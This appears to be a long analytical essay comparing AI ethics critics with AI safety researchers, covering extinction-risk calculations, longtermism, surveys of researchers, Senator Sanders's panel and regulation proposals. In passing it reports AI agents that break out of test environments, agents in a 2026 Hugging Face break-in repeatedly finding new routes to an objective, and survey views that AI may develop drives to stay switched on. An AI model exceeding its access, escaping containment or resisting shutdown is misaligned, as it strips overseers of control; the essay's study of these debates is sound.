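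A programme could also backfire. The AI Now Institute thinks people worried about extinction have helped to speed up the industry. Suppose there is a 51 percent chance that the programme lowers the risk by 0.1 points and a 49 percent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. It still prevents 164,000 deaths on average, so it still comes out ahead. Many people would refuse to let such a narrow margin, which nobody can check, decide where the money goes. They may fear that anyone who imagines a large enough disaster could then claim the whole budget. A defender of the calculation can answer that ignoring an unknown probability amounts to treating it as zero, which is also a guess. The two sides could accept the same figures and still disagree about this.

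The burden of proof raises a similar problem. A government that wrongly chooses the second programme loses 100,000 people, while one that wrongly chooses the first could lose everyone. If the government considers only how bad each mistake would be, very weak evidence is enough to justify the second programme. Criminal courts demand strong evidence because they consider it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

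Häggström thinks the burden of proof is on the critics. He argues that people can probably build, perhaps soon, machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power, and that such machines may have goals that conflict with human welfare. He thinks it would be "epistemically reckless" to conclude from uncertainty about this that such machines are decades away or impossible. He also complains that critics rarely explain where the argument fails, though Richards and colleagues have tried. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics object that safety researchers put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence.

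In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) reserve the term "global priority" for problems that are both the most important and the most urgent. A safety researcher could accept that test and still think extinction meets it, if preventing extinction takes years of work that must start now.

The two sides are closer on what companies should have to prove. Raji and colleagues want sellers to show that their products work, and many safety researchers want developers to show that powerful systems are safe. A law could require both, but charities would still have to decide how to divide their grants.

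### Who suffers, and why

Now suppose that the 100,000 people whom the first programme saves are very badly off, and that a prioritarian counts each of their deaths w times. A weight of 82 might seem enough to make the first programme win. But extinction would kill badly off people too. If a share s of humanity is as badly off as these 100,000, the first programme wins only when

100,000w > 8,200,000 × (sw + 1 − s)

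If s is one tenth, the right-hand side includes 820,000w, so the second programme wins however large w is. Priority for the worst off can change the answer only if s is below about 1.2 percent. If s is 0.1 percent, w has to be more than about 89 to change it.

Concern for the poor is therefore a weaker reason to choose the first programme than it seems, at least when the harm is death. But many of the harms that critics document are wrongful arrests, lost wages or humiliation. People who agree that the worst off should have priority may still disagree about how to weigh those harms against a small chance of death.

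Critics often object to injustice as well as harm, and a count of deaths does not measure injustice. Someone who spends a year in prison because of a false face match may lose no more than someone who spends a year in hospital after an accident, but the state has wronged only the first person and owes them redress. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

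Even so, counting each unjust death as ten accidental ones would not make the first programme the better choice. Injustice can also be a reason to choose the second. A company that knowingly risks everyone's life without asking them arguably wrongs them even if nobody dies. Jacob Coxon had something like this in mind when he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

A rule against trading victims has a more drastic effect, because it forbids sacrificing some people to benefit others, whatever the numbers. If the second programme made models safer by paying workers a pittance to read descriptions of torture, the rule would forbid that. But a government that only funds the second programme doesn't actively harm anyone. It fails to save 100,000 people, so the rule changes the answer only for those who think that failing to save people also counts as trading them.

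Someone could reach the same verdict by comparing people one at a time instead of adding up their losses. Each of the 100,000 will certainly die without the first programme, while nobody loses more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival without the second, so the first should take priority. This reasoning gives weight to each person's claim, but it would also favour saving one person from certain death over cutting a billion people's risk of dying by 1 in 1,000, even though the cut would prevent about a million deaths.

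### What longtermism explains

The calculation depends on longtermism only if it counts people who are not yet born. If humanity's survival would mean 80 billion more people, each counting as much as a person alive today, the break-even cut falls from about 0.0012 to 0.0001 percentage points. Many longtermists expect far more people than that, which would make even smaller cuts worth paying for.

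How much weight people give to future generations also affects how much worse they consider extinction than a catastrophe that humanity survives. If a disaster killed 99 percent of people, 82 million would be left. Someone who counts only people now alive would consider extinction slightly worse than that, while a longtermist would consider it vastly worse, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants. People who aren't longtermists can also think extinction uniquely bad, for example because it would destroy everything that earlier generations built and hoped to pass on.

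Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the case against relying on longtermism with real budgets. They consider measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. For an American, this means a cut of at least 0.055 points in the risk of death:

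0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 American lives

They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total by 7 percent a year for ten years. That gives $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of that is benefits to Americans already alive.

The 0.1-point figure is their own judgement and covers all three dangers. AI safety and governance would take up to $10 billion of the money, so AI projects alone might not pass the test. Still, the result shows that an ordinary cost-benefit argument for preventing catastrophes can be made without counting future generations.

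Shulman and Thornley also explain where longtermism would change policy. A government that thought it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed might build sealed underground colonies to restart civilisation, pay researchers not to develop slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable" and advise longtermists to ask governments for a policy that passes a standard cost-benefit test instead.

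Ignoring the interests of future people can make someone more willing to take risks with AI. If advanced AI might let people alive today live decades longer, someone who considers only their interests might accept a considerable risk of extinction to get the technology sooner. A longtermist would have much more reason to wait.

Longtermism therefore explains why some safety researchers would make sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, or accept long delays to a useful technology, and it may also explain how many of them came to the subject. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes research by Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA that found close ties between AI safety and the longtermist, rationalist and effective altruist movements. But someone doesn't need to be a longtermist to choose a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk over preventing 100,000 certain deaths,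 because the cut would save an expected 8.2 million people now alive. A critic who refutes longtermism, or traces it to eugenics as Gebru and Torres do, still has to reject the estimate or object to adding up small risks.

### Who may decide what counts as a risk

In every version of the example so far, somebody had already decided which two programmes to compare. In a 2023 *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, asked who should make such decisions. According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they argued against a narrow technical approach and wanted more research on "sociotechnical" safety, which studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it.

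The title's question is about standing, meaning who has a right to take part in a decision. Combined with related work, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To call a system safe is to say that its remaining risks are acceptable.
2. Measurements can show how large a risk is, but not whether people should accept it.
3. The people who would bear a risk have a claim to help decide whether to accept it.
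4. At present a small group of technical experts and companies largely decides which AI risks matter and how much of each is tolerable.
5. Knowing how a model works gives them no special authority over other people's values.
6. Other people should therefore have a real say in what "safe" means.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what safety means, and that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety and not only its procedure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that tolerable levels of risk are being set by AI technologists rather than through democratic deliberation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares such technologists to Henry Ford and Robert Moses, who used their technical authority to control the social effects of what they built. At the workshop that Valenzuela and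 Harding describe, Marie-Therese Png of Oxford said that power shapes even the definition of a risk, and that assessments of AI often leave out people in the Global South.

People who accept the same forecasts could still disagree about whose deaths to count, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation shows how much that choice matters. Cutting the chance of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points prevents about five million deaths on average. They count only 181,500 of these because their main calculation takes the American government's perspective, though they acknowledge a case for counting the rest.

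Technical safety research offers some support for including more people. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT proved that, under mild assumptions, a system that maximises only some of the things a person cares about eventually takes so much from the others that the result is arbitrarily bad for that person. At a workshop, Hadfield-Menell suggested applying this result to people in place of things. If a system's designers ignore someone's interests, that person would end up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits. Others at the workshop questioned how well the proof fits real systems, since it assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another.

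Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include the critics by redefining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on both bias and bioterrorism. Conferences, funders and company teams would then stop separating "ethics" from "safety", and governments would listen to experts on both. They respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer by arguing that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm most, though they suspect that other work would reduce harm more.

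This is a sensible way to organise a field, but it does not settle the argument about who is entitled to be heard. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would consult people for what they know about reducing harm, but a parent whom a tax office has wrongly accused has a claim to be heard even without expertise. "Harm reduction" also provides no basis for choosing between the two programmes until someone decides how to weigh a certain death against a small chance of many deaths.

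Others object to the broader definition itself. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, calls it a deliberate confusion of terms. He says there is an obvious difference between protecting civilisation and making sure that an image generator depicts enough mechanics as women in headscarves. The two problems do differ, but a government can discuss them together without thinking them equally serious. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, has the opposite worry. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, had said that AI safety must cover harms to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity, but Chen objected that her speech still tied policy to "safe AI". A critic may want to ask whether a welfare office should use AI at all, and a debate about how to make it safe can skip that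 question.

Companies have tried letting outsiders help set the rules for their models. Google DeepMind researchers drew up rules for a model from discussions with members of four marginalised groups in the United States. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules and propose new ones. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias on one test. In both projects, the rules differed from those developers had written. But researchers at the companies still ran the process, and adopting only rules with wide agreement may favour majorities. The participants also did not help decide whether a company should build the model.

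Safety researchers also answer that no vote can change how large a risk is. An AI agent that can break out of its test environment can do so whatever a citizens' assembly believes. This limits the argument about standing but does not defeat it, because the assembly can still decide whether to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk. A better-informed public might also fear extinction more than the critics do. Future people cannot attend the assembly, so someone has to decide whether anyone should speak for them.

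### What counts as evidence

Some disagreements mix facts and values. Critics tend to trust documented cases and the testimony of people AI has harmed. Ahmed found that AI safety researchers rely a good deal on forecasting and on their own online forums, one of which serves as a kind of journal and accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts.

The record of past forecasts can help answer the factual question of which methods predict events better. How much evidence people should demand before acting also depends on whether they think it is worse to act needlessly or to fail to act when needed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that researchers can test work on existing systems much more easily than work on future ones. That is a good reason to trust results about existing systems more, but not to fund only that work.

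### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The choice between present harms and extinction looks different if present harms can lead to extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes the usual "decisive" scenario, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

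Her example, set in 2040, is a global crisis that no single AI system planned. AI-generated propaganda has made reasoned public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into wars.

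Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but the world recovered, so it gives little reason to think a collapse would be permanent. She also considers the objection that such a process is too complex to predict. She answers that this complexity is realistic, and that researchers could monitor for early warning signs and simulate how harms combine. She gives no probability for her scenario and acknowledges that testing it has barely begun.

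She recommends central, international control over the most advanced AI to prevent a sudden catastrophe, and a network of regulators who share data about different parts of society to prevent a gradual one. Her distinction between the two gives critics a way to take existential risk seriously without believing in superintelligence, and it gives safety researchers a reason to care about disinformation and surveillance beyond the harm they do now.

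It may also change which programme should be chosen. Suppose the first programme, besides preventing 100,000 deaths, makes society more resilient and so cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. It then prevents 920,000 deaths on average, still far fewer than the second programme's 8.2 million. To overtake the second programme, it would have to cut the risk by more than about 0.099 points, almost as much as the second programme, which is designed only for that. Nobody has shown whether fixing today's harms would cut the risk that much.

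## How far the critics agree among themselves

The critics put present harms first, blame corporate power for them, doubt that AGI is near or even well defined, and think that talk of extinction distracts people or advertises AI. These four beliefs support one another. For example, extinction warnings are more likely to waste people's attention if AGI is a long way off. But none of the beliefs entails another, and each has supporters who reject some of the others, although outsiders often treat the four as a single position.

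Senator Bernie Sanders shares the critics' distrust of big AI companies but takes the idea of superhuman AI seriously. Writing in The Nation, Sanders (2026) listed dangers that included wars fought by robot soldiers and higher electricity bills, then asked whether machines that people can't regulate might threaten humanity. Richards and colleagues put documented harms first, but their argument doesn't depend on blaming corporate power, and one of them is a vice president at Google. Aidan Gomez and Nick Clegg both held senior jobs at AI companies when they warned that talk of extinction was a distraction.

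Many people who don't share the critics' politics also doubt AGI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Yann LeCun, who spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist, as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero. LeCun doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence but wants to build it another way. Gary Marcus has a similarly low opinion of language models, yet signed the 2023 pause letter that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors attacked.

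The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to the critics in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They agree with the critics that governments should not plan around superintelligence. But they expect AI to be very useful eventually and want institutions to adapt to it, whereas Bender and Hanna call AI a con.

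### Surveys of AI researchers

Nobody seems to have surveyed the critics as a group, so the closest data come from AI researchers in general. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Only 111 replied, about ten of them safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters.

People who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

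AI ethics critics would accept much of what the "tool" cluster believes about machines. But people in that cluster wanted AGI sooner, while most of the critics don't want anyone to pursue it. Respondents who thought nobody should ever build AGI generally disagreed that people can always switch an AI off, with an average score of 1.8 out of 5, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon. So in this sample, people opposed AGI mainly because they feared it, whereas the critics oppose it and also doubt that it will arrive. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", but Field doesn't report how many others thought so.

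Field suggests that some scepticism about catastrophic risk comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21 percent of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, it had no clear effect on their opinions. The explanation also doesn't fit critics such as Gebru and Torres, who have spent years arguing with that literature.

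O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran a far larger survey in the summer of 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and 7.6 percent started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4.3 percent of those invited.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk. They call this a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers and conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology". The critics could fairly quote that figure against anyone who claims that AI researchers are terrified of their own work. But the critics' own priorities came up only slightly more often, with bias at 4.5 percent and the concentration of power at 3.9 percent, well behind malicious use at 10.6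 percent. Adding answers about profit motives and technology companies to those about concentrated power gives at most 9.2 percent, and adding alignment and advanced AI to existential risk gives at most 9.4 percent. These are upper limits because one answer could count towards as many as three categories.

How much a person worries about a risk is also different from how likely they think it is. Field cites an earlier survey in which roughly 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. Someone could put the chance of disaster at 10 percent and still worry more about fake news, which they see every day.

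On other questions, O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents shared many of the critics' concerns but not their low opinion of the technology. A majority thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities, and two thirds thought people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. A large majority worried that AI would harm some people more than others, and almost all wanted regulators to consider its effects on different groups. More than 65 percent wanted training on publicly available text and images to require explicit permission or allow people to opt out. Yet 87 percent said AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks, and 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24 percent disagreed.

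The survey also partly tests whether the critics' beliefs go together among people outside their circle. Among people who doubted that AGI is inevitable, 10 percent named hype as their main worry, compared with 2 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable. The doubters were also less likely to name existential risk or alignment (1 percent against 5). Both results are consistent with the beliefs going together. But people who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name privacy (5 percent against 2), which is clearly a present harm. The survey predates the agent break-ins of 2026, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer it.

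### Two collections of papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what researchers publish instead of asking what they believe. They collected 1,770 papers from every year of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018, and 1,780 papers on AI safety. One of them read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies.

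The ethics papers dealt mostly with discrimination, exclusion and toxic output, and bias in automated decisions was the most common single topic. Their remedies usually concerned fairness, and less often governance and accountability. This suggests that work at AI ethics conferences is mainly about measuring and repairing faults. However, the categories can't show how many of these researchers also reject AGI or think some systems should not exist.

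The ethics and safety papers overlapped more than the public quarrel would suggest. Researchers in both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, what is wrong with benchmarks, and how to prevent misuse. Their methods differ more. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers also monitor the reasoning that models write down, a method that had not appeared in the ethics papers. The language of the two fields has become more similar, mainly because the language of safety papers has become more like that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that AI writing tools could explain some of this by making everyone's prose more uniform.

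Conference papers also leave out much of what the critics do, such as writing books, organising workers and going to court. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that scholars have begun to study the AI safety community but that nobody has done the same for AI ethics.

### What critics want to happen to AI

The critics disagree more about what should happen to AI than about what is wrong with it. At least five groups take part in the argument, and some people belong to several. Gebru, for example, measured bias in face classifiers, co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots* and traced the pursuit of AGI to eugenics.

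Fairness researchers measure what a system does and try to repair it. Margaret Mitchell argued for this approach before a US Senate subcommittee. In *Oversight of AI* (2024), she asked for rigorous measurement of data, models and whole systems, more effort to foresee harm, and greater transparency. These requests assume that companies will keep building models, and Mitchell herself went to work for a company that hosts them. She accepts much of the critics' case. According to TIME's *Margaret Mitchell*, she thinks that AI is less powerful than many people claim and that talk of doom helps the companies promoting it. She also opposes making AGI the goal of research. But she borrows from AI safety in her argument against fully autonomous agents, and a safety researcher could support most of that argument.

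Critical AI scholars such as Bender and Hanna are more inclined to refuse the technology. Bender says of superintelligence that "it's never gonna happen", and she would like people to stop using the term "AI". Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, fellow critics who think AGI is infeasible in practice, would keep the term because they want to reclaim AI as a tool for studying the mind. On working with safety groups, Bender thinks neither they nor the technology industry's right wing represents most people's interests.

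Labour organisers have less reason to settle what AGI is. A company can replace nurses with a chatbot that does the job badly, so workers can lose their jobs whether or not the machine is intelligent. Refusing AI altogether is also awkward for organisers, because the Kenyan and Latin American data workers who document low pay and traumatic tasks would lose their income if companies stopped building models. Better conditions might suit these workers more than abolition. In Washington, union leaders representing nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers appeared at a press conference with Sanders in spring 2026, although he had already begun to talk about extinction.

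Civil-rights organisations tend to examine one use of AI at a time. The American Civil Liberties Union tested police face recognition and Amnesty International investigated the Dutch benefits model, and neither project required a view about AGI. Such an organisation can want a ban on one product and a right to appeal decisions made with another. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League favours reform in at least some cases, since she welcomed President Biden's executive order, but she objects to ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones.

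Scholars of colonialism and the environment ask who supplies the labour, land, water and electricity that AI needs. Karen Hao compares AI companies to empires, and her comparison doesn't depend on their achieving AGI, because the damage she describes comes from the attempt. Some people in this group have worked alongside safety researchers. Marie-Therese Png complained at a workshop on sociotechnical AI safety that assessments of AI leave out the Global South. Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's energy use, and Mitchell co-wrote the paper against fully autonomous agents.

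### Parrots and flocks

In 2026 two critics fell out over how to describe AI agents. Eryk Salvaggio, who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, had often defended the phrase "stochastic parrot" and had coined "stochastic flocks" for systems of several models working together. By his account in the newsletter's *On Flocks*, he then announced on the social network Bluesky that he was giving up the parrot metaphor for agents, partly because people often stopped listening when they heard it. Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, had also published an article headlined "AI is not a stochastic parrot", though Salvaggio points out that there is more to the article than its headline.

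Bender answered that misogyny had something to do with the hostility to the phrase, and asked Salvaggio to think about the privilege that allowed him to walk away from it. Salvaggio agreed about the misogyny. A week later she read his essay on flocks and objected to its opening words, "AI technology is advancing". She wanted to know which systems he meant and how he was measuring their progress.

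Salvaggio's essay listed problems with AI agents, including unreliable software, faults that compound when models work together, a loss of clear accountability, and growing waste. The phrase "stochastic parrot" covers few of these. It describes how a model produces text and leaves out political economy, meaning who owns the technology, who does the work and who is left worse off. Bender replied that she and Hanna had raised all of these concerns in a chapter of *The AI Con*, and asked whom Salvaggio was arguing with. She had a point, although she has also called labour the biggest omission from the 2021 paper.

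Salvaggio replied that he had been defending the critics against the essay "The left is missing out on AI", which dismissed them because chatbots had become useful. He argued that the serious critics' arguments never depended on AI being useless. He thinks it is counterproductive to insist that a coding assistant doesn't work when talking to someone who finds it helpful but is willing to hear about hidden labour.

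This is too generous as a history of what the critics have argued. Raji and colleagues made "does it work?" the first question to ask of any product, and Bender and Hanna's book relies heavily on products that fail. It is still sound advice, because an argument about wages or electricity can survive the release of a much better model, while an argument that the models are useless may not. The AI Now Institute had already taken the safer course by making a case about power that holds whether or not the technology works.

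Salvaggio wrote the only full account of the quarrel, although he quotes Bender's public posts at length. He ends by saying he can't tell what they disagree about. Much of the dispute does seem to concern words and manners, but the words matter to Bender because, she argues, "artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies. In her view, anyone who writes that AI is advancing has already conceded too much.

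### Senator Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026, Sanders held a 75-minute panel at the US Capitol on the existential threat from AI. The speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and two experts in China. Sanders told them that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Responsible Statecraft reports that the audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists, whom the critics might also hope to persuade.

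Conservatives attacked Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists to a panel on AI. He answered that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists could talk to each other, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports. Five days after the panel, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised it on different grounds in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, where they played clips from it and disputed them. Maréchal, their guest, has worked for digital-rights organisations and was giving her own opinions.

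Maréchal objected to Sanders's comparison with nuclear weapons. She said that nuclear weapons exist and nobody talks as if they make decisions, whereas the panel attributed the danger to an imaginary machine and let the people who build and sell AI escape responsibility. Bender added that in nuclear treaties governments make promises about their own actions, while in an AI treaty they would have to make promises about private companies. That is a real difference, but governments have made such promises before. Under the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals that private companies were making.

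Krueger had said on the panel that the danger came from autonomous agents rather than chatbots. Bender described such agents as text generators connected to other software so that they could take "random actions" in the world. In the break-in at Hugging Face a little over two months later, OpenAI's agents kept finding new routes to the same objective, which is strong evidence against calling such actions random. The break-in does not refute Hanna's main point about agents, which is that people decide which systems to connect them to and how much control to give them.

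Hanna's most important objection was about power. Tegmark had told Sanders that the world could enjoy AI's great benefits if it avoided superintelligence. Hanna took this to mean that he would be content to leave AI companies as powerful as they are if they stopped pursuing superintelligence. If she is right, a successful campaign against superintelligence could satisfy people who mainly fear extinction but not those who mainly fear corporate power.

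The critics agreed with the panel on some points, if somewhat reluctantly. Hanna acknowledged that Sanders also talked about data centres and labour, though she thought he spent too little time on them. Bender admitted that Krueger sounded as if he was holding the companies accountable, and guessed that this was how people like him had won Sanders over. Maréchal had attended the press conference with the union leaders a few weeks earlier. She thought they had described the threat to workers very well, and that Sanders had too, apart from a few remarks about doom.

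Maréchal was less forgiving about alliances. She thinks progressives in Washington mistakenly see effective altruists, many of whom fund or do safety work, as allies because both groups oppose the technology industry's right wing. She added that effective altruists' money for election campaigns, fellowships and research institutes makes an alliance more attractive. Money can influence whom people listen to, but she offered no evidence that it had influenced Sanders, and said that nobody she had asked knew why he had changed his mind.

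Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would probably call the podcast "radical confrontation", their term for attempts to discredit the other side. They accept that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, as when Hanna exposed Tegmark's, but warn that it can crowd out people with mixed or uncertain views. They recommend "critical bridging", in which the two sides state their disagreements openly and work on shared problems. They concede that compromise could weaken rules on AI or give companies an easy way to look responsible. Mitchell's work on agents is closer to critical bridging than the podcast is.

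Sanders did not change course, and in September he planned a bipartisan briefing with Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Common Dreams. By then he was also pushing for a pause on AI, an idea that had divided his allies. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that only two possible Democratic presidential candidates, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, had supported a pause on data centres. About half of those it asked did not respond.

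Environmental critics could support such a pause to save water and electricity, and safety researchers could support it to slow the training of more powerful models. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, asked, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He wanted companies to use the time to pay for better energy infrastructure, which might satisfy some environmental critics. Many safety researchers would want proof that developers could control their systems before building resumed, and a scholar who rejects the technology altogether might prefer that building never resume.

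## The regulation the critics want

AI ethics critics mostly want rules for the ways organisations use AI today and for the companies that sell it. Their fullest list of proposals is the AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, a chapter of *Artificial Power*. In July 2025, more than 90 organisations, including AI Now, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and the service workers' union SEIU, launched the People's AI Action Plan to answer the AI plan that President Trump was about to announce. According to AI Now's launch statement, the coalition shares broad aims and leaves detailed policies to its members, who work on subjects from immigration to climate.

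### From beliefs to rules

Critics who put documented harm first want anyone harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge its decision. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil-rights groups, objected that the ban would leave people without redress when a system denied them life-saving health care. A right to redress has little effect without enforcement. AI Now wants every agency that polices companies that use AI to have staff who can investigate the technology. In January 2025, only two US agencies were known to have such staff, and both teams have since shrunk.

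The coalition behind the People's AI Action Plan also wants teachers, workers, health-care providers and affected communities to decide where organisations use AI, and to have the power to rule out some technologies altogether. It isn't calling for a general ban on AI. The president of the union National Nurses United said that nurses support AI that improves care and oppose AI that employers use to cut labour costs.

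Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came close to what civil-rights groups want. It would have made organisations assess the impact of systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and let people appeal the decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

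The critics' most ambitious proposals come from their belief that corporate power causes the harm. AI Now would bar cloud companies from selling general-purpose models, make the biggest technology companies spin off their cloud businesses, and stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. It also suggests banning big cloud companies from investing in AI start-ups that might compete with them, which would rule out deals like Microsoft's with OpenAI. *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan*, from the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, adds that dominant companies should have to give others fair access to computing power.

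AI Now's most unusual remedy would make companies delete any model they trained on data they had no right to use, along with the data itself. US regulators have already imposed this on companies much smaller than the major AI developers, including the photo app company Everalbum. Deleting a leading language model would destroy far more value, so a court might hesitate to order it, but the threat could still make companies more careful about what they collect.

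Besides laws, AI Now recommends more local organising like the residents' campaigns that led to pauses in building data centres in the Netherlands and Chile. Its co-executive director, Amba Kak, says in the institute's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy* that government policy will not succeed unless people build power from below.

Critics who deny that machines are agents want developers and the organisations that deploy AI to be liable for the damage it does. Heidy Khlaaf made this argument about the break-in at Hugging Face. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 similarly complained in November 2025 that OpenAI was trying to shift the blame for its chatbot's bad legal and medical advice onto users. But denying that machines are agents doesn't settle who should pay. If a hospital's chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, the hospital and the developer could each blame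 the other, so a law would have to divide the responsibility or make both liable.

Doubt about AGI gives critics a reason to distrust rules that apply only to models above some level of computing power or predicted ability. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Researchers commonly estimate the number of operations as

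C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The Dutch benefits model and the American health-care software needed only a minute fraction of that, so such a law would have missed both.

Critics and their allies have objected less to thresholds than to what such laws leave out. In June 2026 more than 130 groups, including AI Now, opposed an earlier draft by the same sponsors. In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, they called the draft's audit proposals legitimate but complained that the draft "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe".

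### Agreement, indifference and conflict

Safety researchers have no common programme either, so the comparison in the table is rough.

| Proposal | Critics | Safety researchers | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests and audits | Want to know whether a product works and whom it harms | Want to find dangerous abilities before release | Agreement on access, less on what to test |
| Incident reports | Want companies to admit failures | Want early warning of loss of control | Agreement |
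| Liability for developers | Want companies to answer for their products | Want companies to take fewer risks | Agreement |
| Right to contest decisions, bans on particular uses | High priority | Rarely a priority | Mostly indifference |
| Breaking up large AI companies | High priority for AI Now | Could slow development or create more developers to watch | Possible conflict |
| Limits on data centres | Want to protect residents, water and energy bills | Some want to slow training | Agreement for different reasons |
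| Pause or ban on more capable systems | Divided | Many support one | Partial conflict |
| Licences to train large models | Fear that they protect big companies | Some support them | Conflict |
| Limits on open model weights | Some fear less scrutiny and more monopoly | Many want them for the most capable models | Conflict |

Audits are the most promising common ground between the critics and AI safety evaluators. AI Now wants outsiders to test AI systems throughout their development and use, and companies to give auditors the information they need. Safety evaluators want much the same access, but the two groups would still compete over what to test first.

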